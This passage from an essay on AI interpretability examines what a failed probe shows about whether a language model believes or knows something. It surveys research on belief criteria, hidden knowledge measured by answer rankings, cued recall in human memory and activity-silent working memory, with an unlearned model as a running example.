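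Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal marker of truth to work like a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent across reworded and logically related sentences, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to choose its output. Each requirement can be met to a greater or lesser degree. In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had trained to recognise true statements. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60% when the data included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes were evidently detecting a feature that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

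Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be useful to people studying the model, so a state that worked like a belief but couldn't be interpreted or measured would not qualify. Failed probes therefore count for more on their account than on the others. If every available method failed, the model would lack a belief-like representation in their sense, even if a better method later found one. That standard may suit researchers who want to interpret a model, but it would be dangerous for a developer checking whether a model had lost its weapons knowledge.

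Before retraining, the unlearned model probably has no representation of the dates that it can use. Herrmann and Levinstein's account concerns activations, so a failed probe is directly relevant to whether the model has such a representation, even though the weights may still store the dates. They hesitate to require that a model's beliefs stay consistent while training changes its weights, so their criteria would allow the model to lose a belief during unlearning and regain it during retraining.

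### Justification and reliability

Many philosophers hold that a true belief is not enough for knowledge, since a lucky guess can be true. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. One definition requires a justification, which could be a sound explanation from the model or a training document that states the fact. But a justified belief can also be true by luck. In a well-known example, a man sees a dog, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because a real sheep is standing out of sight. Another definition therefore requires the believer to reach the truth by aiming at it.

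Fierro and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict one another, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires wholly consistent beliefs. It did know this under a definition that requires justification, because it gave a correct explanation when asked for one. It also knew this under a definition that requires only that a belief usually lead to correct predictions, since most mammals do not lay eggs.

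The explanation is weak evidence of justification unless it reflects how the model reached its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people can easily justify a model's decisions in convincing ways that do not match how the model works.

In a 2024 survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with the definition based on aiming at the truth, while 47% and 57% agreed with the one based on justification. When asked whether language models currently know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. These answers concern older models.

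The biography model's answer is arguably justified, because its training text states where Anya works. But the model is confident of the answer only after one particular text, so it is doubtful that this counts as a belief, and it may reach the answer through her date and city of birth instead of her name. The unlearned model is not confident of the dates before retraining, so it has no belief to justify. A probe might help show that a belief is missing, but it would not usually test justification. One exception is the linear probe that Fierro and colleagues suggest using to check whether a model can tell reliable training data from unreliable data. If that probe failed, all the usual explanations for a failed probe would still apply.

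### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by degrees. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each of them using information from the model, and compute

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as its probability of generating the answer, or of generating "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can also use activations. If an internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

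The internal method was a linear probe, trained on other questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. One test question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
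| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Ranked by probability, "Volvo" is above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 1. But none of its scores reaches 0.5, the usual threshold, so a researcher who used the probe to accept or reject each answer separately would have recorded a failure on the same activations.

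Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher when measured with the probe than with the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so models differ greatly in how much knowledge they fail to express.

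In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. A count that used explicit conditions, including a probability below 1% for the right answer, gave 7.2%. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples.

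The probe may succeed partly by using clues. For example, "Volvo Buses" shares a word with the question, and a probe could learn to favour such answers. Gekhman and colleagues chose types of fact that are hard to guess, but running the same probe on models that had never learned these facts would be a better check. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, and that wrong answers based on strong associations can arise in nearly the same way as right ones. A probe for correctness might therefore also confuse the two kinds of answer, although this one did rank "BMW" low.

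Gekhman and colleagues say a model knows an answer perfectly if K is 1, even if it never gives that answer. This is reasonable on the informational account. On Harding's account, it is doubtful that the activations represent the answer for the task of answering questions, because the model hardly seems to use the information when it generates a reply. Their definition of hidden knowledge, like Harding's test for information, requires only one successful internal method, so a failed probe would not show that a model has no hidden knowledge.

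### Available but not accessible

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) drew a related distinction in human memory. They called a memory available if a person still stores it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Their participants studied lists of 12 to 48 words under category headings and then tried to recall the words. Those who saw the category names again during the test recalled more words than those who did not. Many people in the second group must therefore have stored words that they could not retrieve without the category names.

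A cue can also help someone guess. A person who sees the heading "metals" might write "iron" without remembering it from the list. The same problem arises in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. When the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 models made on English questions. But a model that knows only that the answer is a city could guess "Paris" from "P".

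To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues took questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely choices. They paired questions that had the same type of answer and gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of the right answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They compared the model's confidence after each token in cases where it had given the two tokens about equal probability. If the token only narrowed the options, the model should have been equally confident after either one. Four models were more confident after the right token in 60 to 67% of cases, where 50% would be chance. This suggests that they often had some information about the answer beyond what the token supplied. It does not show this for any particular question, since a model with no such information would still be more confident after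 the right token about half the time.

In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, Anya's employer is available to the biography model and accessible from her biography, but not from her name alone. The dates are available to the unlearned model but not accessible until someone retrains it.

### Silent working memory

Neuroscientists have also disputed what a failed probe shows. In a typical experiment, a person holds two items in mind for a few seconds, and a cue indicates which one the next test will concern, though the person may still need the other later. Researchers train a decoder, the equivalent of a probe, to identify the items from brain activity. It can usually identify the cued item, but its score on the other often falls to chance. *Premembering Experience* points out that people can still use the other item afterwards, so they have not forgotten it.

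One explanation, called activity-silent memory, is that the brain stores the unattended item in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, without keeping any neurons active. To look for it, researchers disturbed the brain and measured its response. Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015) flashed a bright, irrelevant image while people remembered the angle of a striped pattern, and recorded the electrical response at the scalp. They compared the method to echolocation in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*. Rose and colleagues (2016) found that a magnetic pulse briefly made an unattended item decodable again, and Wolff and colleagues (2017) found the same with a visual flash.

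The flash did not bring back items that people had been free to discard, according to *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, a 2021 paper by Barbosa and colleagues. The flash alone therefore evidently did not create the signal. *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory* also reproduced the effect in a simulated network that stored items in its connections. A uniform pulse of activity made an unattended item decodable, and a stronger pulse improved recall of unattended items but worsened recall of the attended one. The simulation shows that silent storage could explain the results, but not that the brain works this way.

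Later researchers questioned whether the activity had ever stopped. Christophel and colleagues (2018) found that visual cortex carried only the attended item, while areas further forward in the brain carried the unattended item too. Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed the data from the flash experiments and concluded that electrical activity had continued to carry the unattended items. The original analysis had too little statistical power to detect them, but the researchers could decode them from the strength of a particular brain rhythm instead of the raw voltage. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* reports a similar gap in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques. Decoding accuracy for an earlier stimulus fell to chance and later rose again, but the paper cautions that other brain areas may have carried the stimulus in between.

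These explanations resemble those for failed probes on networks. Barbosa and colleagues' result also shows that recovery after a disturbance does not prove the information was absent from the activity beforehand.

The comparison with networks fails in other ways. Scalp recordings blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons, whereas a researcher can read every activation in a network exactly. Silent working memory would depend on connections that change within seconds, but a transformer's fixed weights are closer to long-term memory. A flash contains no information about the angle of a pattern, while retraining changes the model's weights and could supply clues to the missing facts if the researcher retrained it on related ones. The people in these experiments could still report the unattended item, so the researchers knew the memory existed and only had to find out where. Researchers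 testing an unlearned model don't know whether the fact still exists.
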